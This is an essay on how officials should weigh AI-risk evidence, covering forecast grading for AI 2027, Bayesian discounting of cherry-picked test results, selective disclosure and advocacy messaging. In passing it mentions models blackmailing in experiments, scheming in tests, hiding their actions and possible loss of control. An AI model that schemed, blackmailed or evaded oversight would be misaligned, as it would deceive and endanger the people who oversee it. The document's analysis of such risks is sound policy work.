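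Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, had not fully trusted the original model either. It gave him a date of December 2028 for an AI system that codes better than the best people, but he expected 2030 because he thought the model probably contained mistakes he hadn't found. The story put this in March 2027, so a reader who remembered only the story would not know that he expected it to take years longer.

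### The authors grade themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimate the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means exactly on schedule. They conclude that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives some of the results.

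| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Their method gives readers something more specific to dispute than a general impression. They list their misses and published a spreadsheet of the predictions. They also admit that a graph they released with the scenario contained an error. Progress on coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario's timing, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph.

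But the forecasters graded their own predictions, and grading involves choices. The 65% figure is an average across categories of predictions. Across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They chose the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative.

Some of their other grades are more generous. They gave an "on track" grade to the scenario's claim that by late 2025 AI could offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. Their reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels, although both companies had described those steps as precautions. In the paper by Hong and colleagues, dated six days after the grades appeared, beginners with AI did no better on the core tasks.

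Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead regraded the scenario in August 2026. They put the pace of AI progress at roughly 70–90% of the forecast, depending on the method, and used about 75% as their single figure. This doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up since February, because they had also removed the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the SWE-bench miss had been one of the worst.

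In the scenario, China's government was also combining the country's AI projects by then, and the leading American company was well protected against criminal hackers. The authors accept that neither seems to have happened. Their largest numerical error was on public interest in AI. They suspect that the survey they chose was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when their forecast was wrong.

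Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows a comparison with a wider group of forecasters, though it is not fully independent because the AI Futures Project helped write it. Those forecasters also expected faster progress on SWE-bench than there was, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Because other forecasters made similar mistakes, an accurate revenue figure or an inaccurate benchmark score is weak evidence of whether the distinctive claims in *AI 2027* are right.

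### Do the grades test the ending?

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which people keep control of AI and one in which they lose it. The story is the same until the endings split, so what happened in 2025 and 2026 fits both equally well. Even if every prediction before the split came true, that would not help a reader judge which ending is more likely.

The grades are evidence about how soon the choice might arrive. The scenario appeared in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months would become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the rapid improvement that the scenario places in 2027 would start late that year. Its authors thought the growth of computing power would slow, and moved the start to mid-2028. Someone who had expected AI progress to stall should take these dates more seriously after seeing the grades.

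That can raise the estimated risk of catastrophe without making AI systems any more likely to turn against people:

P(catastrophe by 2030) = P(superintelligence by 2030) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence by 2030)

Suppose a minister puts the first probability at 10% and the second at 20%, which makes the risk 2%. If the grades persuade the minister to double the first probability, the risk doubles to 4%. Most of the disagreement about AI risk is about the second probability, which is still 20%.

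A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that revenue and benchmark scores can be graded, but claims that a system shares its makers' intentions can't be until something goes badly wrong. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can provide some evidence about such claims before then. Kokotajlo described the attack in Senate testimony on 30 September 2026, according to Yeni Asya's *Yapay zekanın risklerine karşı uzmanlardan uyarı*. He also warned that the race to superintelligence could lead to bioterrorism, concentrate power and make a world war more likely.

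### What could be checked

Researchers could test Amodei's warning because he named a capability and a period. They can measure in a laboratory whether beginners do better with AI than without it, and repeat the trial with newer models and more people. But he never said how much better beginners would have to do for the warning to be right. If he had predicted that AI would triple their chance of completing a given set of tasks by July 2026, the senators could have asked for a trial large enough to check. A trial could not have shown how many people want to carry out such an attack, so the senators would still have needed intelligence on that.

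*AI 2027* was easier to check because it attached numbers to particular months. Those numbers stop short of what most worries its authors.

On 5 October 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to New York's city council. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own…’* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded from their answers that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening". Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, told the same hearing that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The council had no way to check this rough estimate.

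## How much should an official discount an argument chosen to persuade?

The New York councillors had to decide how far to trust Jacob Coxon and the executives at the hearing, whose companies could gain or lose money from whatever the council did next. Nearly everyone who briefs an official wants something. Ignoring the speaker's motives and considering only the argument leads to mistakes, and so does dismissing anything an interested party says.

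### Ignoring the motive or dismissing the claim

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within legal limits. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but they could still be sound. C. S. Lewis invented Ezekiel Bulver to mock this habit. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man.

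Ignoring a speaker's motive works well when listeners can examine the whole argument themselves. Anyone can dispute Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe without knowing who employed him. But a minister who hears about a laboratory test usually depends on the speaker to say what else the laboratory found, and the speaker's motive can affect what they disclose.

In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the case for dismissing an argument chosen to persuade. He imagines a diamond hidden in one of two boxes, each with a different owner. A "clever arguer" works for whichever owner bids more. He writes at the bottom of a page that this owner's box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with arguments. A curious inquirer studies the boxes first and writes the conclusion last. Yudkowsky points out that although the two pages may look alike, the arguer's conclusion is evidence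 only of which owner paid more.

He is right about the conclusion, which would have been the same wherever the diamond was. But the arguments above it may still be evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues that it is often hard to argue convincingly for something false, so a convincing argument gives us some reason to believe its conclusion. How much reason depends on how easily the arguer could have found an equally good argument if the diamond had been in the other box.

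### One alarming result out of ten

Yudkowsky continues the story in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on Read the Sequences. The law now forbids the arguer to lie but lets him withhold facts. He truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. A buyer who can inspect the box can add up all the signs, but one who has only the arguer's word must also consider which signs the arguer left out.

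An official is in much the same position when an advocate describes an alarming test of an AI system. Suppose researchers have run ten tests. Each had a 40% chance of looking alarming if the system is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe, independently of the others. The official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous.

If someone picks one of the ten tests at random and it looks alarming, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and the official's estimate rises to about 18%.

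Now suppose an advocate has seen all ten results and shows the official an alarming one whenever there is one to show. The official may read exactly the same page as before. But all the official can conclude from it is that at least one test in ten looked alarming, which would probably happen with a safe system too:

P(at least one alarming result if dangerous) = 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994

P(at least one alarming result if safe) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893

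likelihood ratio ≈ 0.994 / 0.893 ≈ 1.11

The estimate should rise only to about 11%. The advocate has said nothing false, but choosing which result to present removed most of its value as evidence.

A full report is worth much more. If four of the ten tests looked alarming and six did not, the ratio is

(0.4 / 0.2)⁴ × (0.6 / 0.8)⁶ ≈ 16 × 0.178 ≈ 2.85

and the estimate rises to about 24%. So with a careful official, this advocate would have done better to hand over everything, including the six reassuring results. With a careless one, the advocate does better by describing the four alarming tests and keeping quiet about the rest. An official who treats those four as the only tests will multiply the odds by 2 four times and arrive at 64%.

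Many people would fail to allow for the information they weren't shown. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke ran experiments on how people form beliefs when they see only a selected part of the information. A substantial fraction of participants estimated the average of all the information by averaging only the part they saw.

There is no fixed discount for an argument chosen to persuade, because its value depends on how much the advocate had to choose from:

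| Tests the advocate could choose from | Likelihood ratio of one alarming result | Official's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.61 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 10% |

The discount also depends on how rare alarming results are when the system is safe. Suppose each test has only a 4% chance of looking alarming if the system is dangerous and a 1% chance if it is safe. An alarming result from a random test is then four times as likely if the system is dangerous. If an advocate picks the result out of ten tests, that ratio falls only to about 3.5, because ten tests of a safe system would usually produce no alarming results. The official's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous should rise from 10% to 28%, instead of the 31% that a random test would justify.

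The blackmail experiment used hundreds of prompts, so it resembles the case in which the advocate has many tests to choose from. But break-ins at real organisations, like those in 2026, should be rare if companies can contain their AI agents. An official therefore has much less reason to discount them just because campaigners are keen to mention them.

Officials often don't know whether an advocate has selected the evidence. If the official in the example thinks the result is equally likely to have been picked from ten or to have come from a random test, the two probabilities of seeing it are about 0.70 and 0.55. Their ratio is 1.28, which raises the estimate to about 12%. This is much closer to the 11% for a picked result than to the 18% for a random one, because an advocate who picks will nearly always have an alarming result to show, while a random test usually won't produce one.

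### When silence is evidence

An advocate who shows no alarming results may also be giving the official information. If the official knows that the advocate has seen all ten results and would have shown an alarming one, the official can conclude that none were alarming. All ten would be unalarming 0.6% of the time with a dangerous system and 10.7% of the time with a safe one, so the official's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous should fall from 10% to about 0.6%. That is a far bigger change in the odds than any single alarming result would justify.

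In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how far this reasoning can go. Suppose officials know that every AI company has run the same ten tests. A company can publish its results or withhold them, but it can't fake them, and publishing costs nothing. Each company wants to look as safe as possible, so a company with no alarming results will publish. Officials can then infer that any silent company has at least one. A company with exactly one doesn't want officials to mistake it for a company with six, so it publishes too. The same reasoning then applies to companies with two alarming results, then three, and so on. Eventually only a company with alarming results on all ten tests has nothing to gain by publishing, so officials can assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

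Buyers can apply the same logic to a salesman. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which a furnace has a low lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate. But if the salesman also knows how often the furnace breaks down and hasn't mentioned it, the customer should suspect that the figure wouldn't help sell it.

In practice, companies withhold a great deal without officials assuming the worst, partly because officials seldom know what a company has found. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that Grossman and Milgrom's result does not hold when the audience is also unsure what the speaker knows. Its example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who repeatedly told senators in 2007 that he could not recall how several prosecutors came to be dismissed. A witness could give that answer whether he had forgotten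 or was hiding something.

This uncertainty can have a large effect. If there is an even chance that the advocate with nothing to show never saw the ten results, the official's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 9%, not to 0.6%. A company that wants to hide bad results therefore benefits if outsiders don't know which tests it has run. If developers had to register each safety test before running it, officials would at least know which results to ask for.

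Silence can also have an innocent explanation, as with the biology findings that Amodei gave the Senate only in outline. Officials can then ask for a private briefing or send a specialist who is cleared to see the results. They learn more from a refusal than from the original silence.

Campaign groups mostly cite research that other people have published, so an official can spend an afternoon looking up what they left out. Officials can't check AI companies as easily, because much of what the companies know is unpublished.

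### The prosecutor and the judge

Even a speaker who discloses every result can influence an official by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report everything the investigation finds. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

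Both of them think at the start that there is a 30% chance of guilt. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also does so for three innocent defendants in every seven:

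| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 / 60, or 50%. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60 of every 100 defendants go to prison although the judge knows that only 30 are guilty.

The judge's beliefs are correct throughout. The average of a 50% chance of guilt in 60 cases and no chance in 40 is 30%, the same as at the start. The prosecutor succeeds because convicting is a yes-or-no decision. Making the judge more certain that 40 defendants are innocent doesn't change their verdicts, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway. The prosecutor can therefore give up those cases and raise the judge's estimate of guilt in the other 60 just enough to get convictions.

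The investigation also doesn't help the judge. Acquitting everyone would have given the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, the judge rightly acquits 40 people and rightly convicts 30, which is again 70 right verdicts.

A minister deciding whether to regulate an AI system can be in the same position. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous and will regulate if that estimate reaches 20%. An advocate who wants regulation could design a test that flags every dangerous system and four in nine safe ones. In 100 such cases, the test would flag 10 dangerous systems and 40 safe ones. The minister's estimate after a flag would be 10 / 50, or 20%, so the minister would regulate in 50 cases instead of the 10 in which the system was dangerous. A company facing a minister already inclined to regulate would want a test that passes every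 safe system and as many dangerous ones as possible while a pass still persuades the minister not to regulate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician. The politician chooses a policy from a continuous range, so there is no threshold the lobbyist needs to push them past. In the model, the lobbyist does best to fund either a study that reveals everything or no study at all, depending on how closely the lobbyist's aims follow the public interest. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that real lobbyists and politicians may want different things from those in the model.

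### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm?

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down, and sometimes make both charges about the same company.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the charge of exaggeration in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, whereas tobacco companies called for more research. The AI companies can then claim that only they can control what they have built. As evidence, he points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. He adds that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated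 the extinction warning that September, praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. But the facts he cites also fit other explanations. An insincere executive would have ignored the moratorium, but one who was frightened of AI might have ignored it too, expecting rivals to do the same. Kayser-Bril also notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how unusual the AI companies' trick is, but it is also a reason to doubt that advertising a product's dangers is good business.

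If he is right, the executives would give the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous. The warnings would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and an official should ignore them rather than treat them as evidence that AI is safe. A lobbying strategy from 2023 also can't explain why Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were describing these dangers years earlier.

When parliamentarians say the warnings are hype, García Martínez cites Hinton and several members of AI companies' safety teams, particularly at OpenAI, who have resigned after losing trust in their employers. This is a good answer to the claim that people issue these warnings only for money, because someone who gives up valuable shares to speak is probably sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

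Resignations are also easy to cherry-pick. If one employee in 200 would leave in alarm even from a company whose systems were safe, a company with 4,000 staff would produce 20 such people for an advocate to cite. An official would learn more from the share of the safety team that left, what they had seen that outsiders hadn't, and what the colleagues who stayed say. Independent scientists don't depend on a company's share price, but they have reputations and research budgets to protect, and a few have books to sell.

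Companies have just as clear an interest in keeping officials calm about AI, since binding rules could delay their products and raise their costs. Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 AI-related meetings with the UK's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, according to lgonza and a co-author, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. The records don't show what anyone said, but several parliamentarians and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. If fear of extinction were mainly a sales technique, one might expect the firms' lobbyists to use it more. García Martínez is a campaigner reporting what others said, so this evidence counts only a little against the charge of hype.

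Sceptics select their evidence too. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told a Senate forum that phrases like "God-like AI" convey a narrative rather than facts. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider is a fair example of clever people fearing something harmless. But it is one example from a long history of new technologies, and someone who wanted to alarm the senators could have chosen one that did great harm, such as asbestos.

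Asking whether AI resembles a particle accelerator is more useful to an official than asking who pays for the think tank. Omaar conceded that some experts warn of the danger while others dismiss it, that policymakers can't know which group is right, and that they will have to contend with the possible risks. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would develop tests for AI as capable as people and plan what to do if anyone built it. Her concession deserves more weight than her comparison of AI to a particle accelerator, because a speaker who wanted only to calm the senators would have left the concession out.

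A claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the interests or aims of whoever makes it. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that its safety review of Mythos Preview had missed the most concerning behaviour, so that admission is better evidence than its praise for the model. Nostalgebraist's report that a model schemed in his own, more realistic scenarios is convincing partly because he had set out to show that the original experiment was silly. But a speaker can also use candour to persuade. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy a certain car becomes more credible to the rest.

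Campaigners need alarm to attract supporters and donations, and they keep the arguments that audiences respond to. AlgorithmWatch competes for the same officials' attention by warning of different harms, so a reader could use Kayser-Bril's reasoning to dismiss his own article too. But many people join a campaign because they are already worried, so their motive to alarm others often results from their belief in the risk rather than causing it. An official who knows that a campaigner wants to frighten people should ask what the campaigner has left out, though knowing the motive doesn't show what that is.

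### Questions for the person giving the briefing

An official who has only a few minutes for questions should probably start by asking how many tests there were and what the others found. In the example with ten tests, the official was at 11% after seeing one alarming result that the advocate had picked. The answer could move that estimate a long way in either direction:

| Alarming results out of ten | Official's estimate |
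|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 46% |

If the advocate doesn't know how many tests there were, the official can ask who does. If the advocate knows but won't say, the official should assume the answer would weaken the case, unless there is a good reason for secrecy.

The official should also ask what the advocate would have expected to see if the claim were false. Someone who says that AI systems are dangerous because they misbehave in tests should be able to say how a safe system would have behaved. If the advocate takes misbehaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence that the system is hiding something, they would have reached the same conclusion after any result. The system may be hiding something, but the test can't be the evidence for it. Likewise, a company that calls its model safe because it passed a test should have to say what result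 would have stopped the release.

Asking for missing results doesn't protect against a prosecutor who reports everything. The official has to ask who designed the test, how many versions they tried, and how often it raises the alarm about a system that everyone agrees is harmless. But the judge in the example knew the rate of false alarms and still did no better than by acquitting everyone. A second test that the prosecutor didn't design would have helped. Even if it were right only 80% of the time, using it to check the 60 defendants who looked guilty would raise the number of right verdicts among them from 30 to 48, and the total from 70 in 100 to 88. An independent check is most valuable when the evidence has only just persuaded the official to act.

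Sources that agree may not be independent, so the official can ask each of them how they first came to believe the claim. Three people who resigned from the same team may have seen the same document, and two newspapers may have interviewed the same campaigner.

Finally, the official should find out what the best-informed opponent says. The advocate can help, since people who know a subject well can usually describe the strongest objection to their own view, but it is better to ask the opponent directly and let each side reply to the other. Hearing both sides helps much less if each brings only its favourite result. In the example, an advocate with one alarming test and a company with one reassuring test would together leave the official at about 11%. If the advocate brings every alarming result and the company brings every reassuring one, the official sees all ten and can reach 24%, even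 though neither side meant to give a balanced account. This works only if both sides have seen the results, and in a dispute between a campaign group and an AI company, often only the company has.

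## Should advocates lead with the argument they believe or the one that works?

The advocate usually decides what a meeting with an official is about. Suppose an advocate mainly fears that people will lose control of AI, but legislators listen more closely when she talks about jobs, child safety, terrorism or rivalry with China. She has to decide whether to start with her main fear or with one of those topics.

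### Lying, misleading, choosing and translating

There are several ways to fit an argument to an audience, and some are more honest than others:

- She lies if she says that bioterrorism worries her most.
- She misleads if she talks about nothing but bioterrorism and lets the legislator conclude that it worries her most.
- She chooses among sincere reasons if she thinks a bill would help with both dangers and presents the one this legislator cares about.
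- She translates if she keeps her reason but uses familiar words, for instance by telling a defence official that an AI agent that hides its actions is like a disloyal employee.

It can be hard to tell whether an advocate is only choosing which argument to present or is misleading the listener, because the difference depends on what the listener will conclude. A legislator deciding whether laboratories should report break-ins may not care which danger motivates the advocate, but a minister who wants to know what experts fear does. Suppose ten experts brief the minister and five of them fear loss of control, but four of those five talk only about bioterrorism. Nobody has said anything false, but the minister hears only one expert mention loss of control and reasonably takes it for a fringe worry.

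Putting an argument in the audience's own terms can mislead them. A defence official who hears an AI system compared to a disloyal employee may conclude that AI systems resent their owners, because disloyal employees usually want money or revenge. The advocate can prevent this by explaining that the comparison does not extend to motives.

### Starting with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should begin with harms people already worry about. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This kept people from giving every message high marks, as they might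 on an ordinary rating scale.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

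A ranking also doesn't show how much the messages differ in practice. Extinction could come last even if a message about it would lead 11% of people to contact their representative and a message about jobs would lead 12%. The winning theme, jobs, may be less useful than it looks. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

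The participants were members of the public, so the test provides little evidence about what would persuade a minister in a private meeting. Trippenbach and colleagues expect these messages to work indirectly, by making voters care enough about AI that politicians have to act. The 2021 experiment with American state legislators provides some evidence about officials themselves. Emails about competition with China attracted no more interest than emails about ethics, so rivalry may be a less reliable opening than some advocates assume.

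One part of the plan is not fully candid. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, partly because events that come easily to mind seem common. Parents and legislators have good reason to care about such a death. But if a campaigner knows that the story will make listeners overestimate how often this happens, she misleads them unless she also says how many cases are known.

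The better argument for leading with what works is that people can support the same law for different reasons. One legislator may want companies to test chatbots before release to protect children, another to protect banks from hackers, and a third because she fears losing control of AI. None of them has been tricked if the tests serve all three purposes. Trippenbach and colleagues think anger over chatbot suicides could lead to safety testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophes. They concede that it could instead lead only to age limits on chatbots.

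### A case that doesn't depend on future generations

Many people who work on existential risk are moved by the thought of everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this concern. Many voters don't share it, and giving it overwhelming weight would require governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk.

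They offer governments a more familiar argument. American agencies already put a value on preventing deaths when they decide, for example, how much to spend on safer roads. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the expected number of American lives saved is

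0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

The benefit is about $1.27 trillion at $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley discount it at 7% a year for ten years because it would arrive over a decade, which leaves $646 billion. That is well above the cost, even without counting benefits to people in other countries. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

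The calculation depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement, not a measurement. On the same cautious assumptions, the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. A smaller country paying for the package alone would find it much harder to justify, because fewer of its own citizens would benefit.

AI also accounts for no more than $10 billion of the cost. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, so the package could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. On its own, $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. An official who takes the danger at all seriously might well accept that. This calculation supports research and better oversight, but it doesn't show that a prohibition on superintelligence would be worthwhile, since that could cost vastly more.

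Advocates can make this public argument without being deceptive, even though a different one moves many of them. Shulman and Thornley believe the calculation, and they published it alongside the argument about future generations. They also say that people who care about the distant future shouldn't use cost-benefit analysis in public while privately lobbying for more. They argue that advocates should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that voters who suspected a hidden agenda might refuse to cooperate at all. Anyone who wants the government to do more for future generations should try to persuade the public. If each American became willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild after a disaster.

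An advocate can apply the same rule to other arguments by asking only for policies that the stated reason would justify.

### Saying what you fear

Nate Soares thinks many advocates are being cowardly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe people out and that the process might start within three years.

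Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which doesn't require being rude or claiming to be certain. An advocate can tell a senator that they can work together wherever their interests overlap, even if they disagree. Soares objects when someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". This hides what the speaker believes, though it may sound modest. It also resembles many other appeals to tiny chances of disaster, which people have learned to ignore.

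Soares thinks that when advocates substitute another argument for the one they believe, it backfires because listeners can tell something is missing. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens human extinction and to write rules strong enough to match. In his view, a bill that mainly asked companies for annual safety reports made no sense as a response to extinction, so politicians took it for an attempt to hold back an ordinary industry. A friend who had helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed.

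Soares admits that the veto is little evidence for any of these views over the others, because something like it was to be expected under each of them. He also recalls thinking at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he says this could be hindsight. Two people who agreed about the politics could therefore have chosen different bills if one mainly wanted a law that year and the other mainly wanted legislators to understand the danger.

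Soares has better evidence from the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a very blunt book. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports that famous people whom they emailed without an introduction seldom replied. Most people working in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, although a few praised the book privately. Their praise shows that a blunt message can impress serious people, but most of the officials who vote on laws wouldn't comment. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison.

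ControlAI's experience is more relevant because it involves legislators. One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met signed its statement on extinction, though people had said none would. But that doesn't show that a statement about jobs or children would have attracted fewer signatures.

### When the law solves a different problem

A substitute argument can succeed completely and still leave the advocate's main fear untouched. Each argument in this table could easily lead to a law that does what its supporters want:

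| Argument | Law it might produce | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take people's jobs | Retraining and wage support | None |
| Chatbots harm children | Age limits | None |
| Terrorists could use AI | Filters that block dangerous answers | Little |
| China may get ahead | Subsidies for faster development | Could increase it |

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023) uses terrorism as an example. Suppose legislators ban public access to any model that can help with a biological weapon or that users can trick into ignoring its safety rules. AI companies then spend billions on preventing such tricks and remove dangerous biology from their training data. They can then legally keep training more capable systems whose goals nobody has checked.

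The advocate must now explain a second danger. Legislators had expected to benefit from AI once companies fixed the first problem, and they may be annoyed to learn that she was worried about something else all along. The companies have already paid to comply and will oppose her. The post describes a real difficulty, although its author later added that it no longer fully represents their views.

Some invented numbers show what the advocate has to weigh. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. A bill requiring biological filters has a 40% chance of passing and would remove none of that risk. A bill that stops companies from training more capable systems until they can show they control them has only a 10% chance of passing, but would remove a fifth of the risk. For each bill,

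expected reduction = chance of passing × share of the risk removed × risk

The result is zero for the first bill and 0.1 × 0.2 × 10%, or 0.2 percentage points, for the second. An advocate who judged her work by the number of laws passed would choose the first. That bill may still be worth passing to prevent terrorism, but she shouldn't count it as progress against the danger she fears most.

That conclusion changes if the filter bill has useful side effects. Suppose it creates an inspectorate that later starts checking whether companies can control their systems, and so removes 5% of the risk. The expected reduction is then 0.4 × 0.05 × 10%, which is also 0.2 points. The dispute between Trippenbach and colleagues and the advocates of candour is largely about how often such side effects occur. Campaigners can make them more likely by asking from the start for powers that would be useful against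 both dangers.

One commenter on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* defended imperfect laws with a rough calculation. If there is an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly enough to give people warnings, and a strategy has a 50% chance of working in that case but none otherwise, its overall chance is 40%, much better than a strategy with a 5% chance of working however fast AI advances. Someone who expects a sudden takeover will reject the 80% estimate, and so may disagree with the commenter about which laws to seek even if they agree entirely about what persuades legislators.

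Some campaigners try to avoid the mismatch. ControlAI says on its American website that it does not support policies that fail to deal with extinction. In Britain, its supporters have proposed a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, which follows from the warning they gave. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, Parliament had not previously considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. The power might not work against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, but legislators at least know which danger it is meant to address.

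### Officials who have never heard the argument

In 2026 some campaigners argued that the choice of message mattered less than the number of conversations, because most officials had never heard the case about loss of control. They had reviewed 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, of which about 7% raised something like loss of control and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable disaster. This fits García Martínez's impression that most British lawmakers knew little about AI.

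However, it is hard to tell why a submission leaves out an argument. The writers may never have heard it, may have found it weak, or may have believed it and kept quiet. About ten campaign groups once sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific danger, although most of them had signed a public call for limits on the most dangerous uses of AI. The groups worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading.

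If these campaigners are right, an advocate who gets only one meeting with a minister and uses it to talk about jobs may have given up the minister's only chance to hear about loss of control. A minister who never hears the argument can't check it, reject it or ask an opponent about it. But more meetings would not show that the argument is sound, and newcomers like those at the Harvard lecture may be the easiest people to persuade.

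The campaigners also recommend repetition, since officials tend to act only after hearing the same thing from several people. They want groups to agree on a few shared demands, as the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons did. This is sensible, but the groups should tell officials that they are working together, so that nobody mistakes coordination for independent agreement.

### Can a campaign be honest?

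Critics have told Soares that he is trying to escape a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness, much like the one Schneider described for climate scientists. He mostly answers that candour works. If he is right, advocates don't have to choose between the two, but those who are honest only because it works have no reason to stay honest when a test shows that something else works better.

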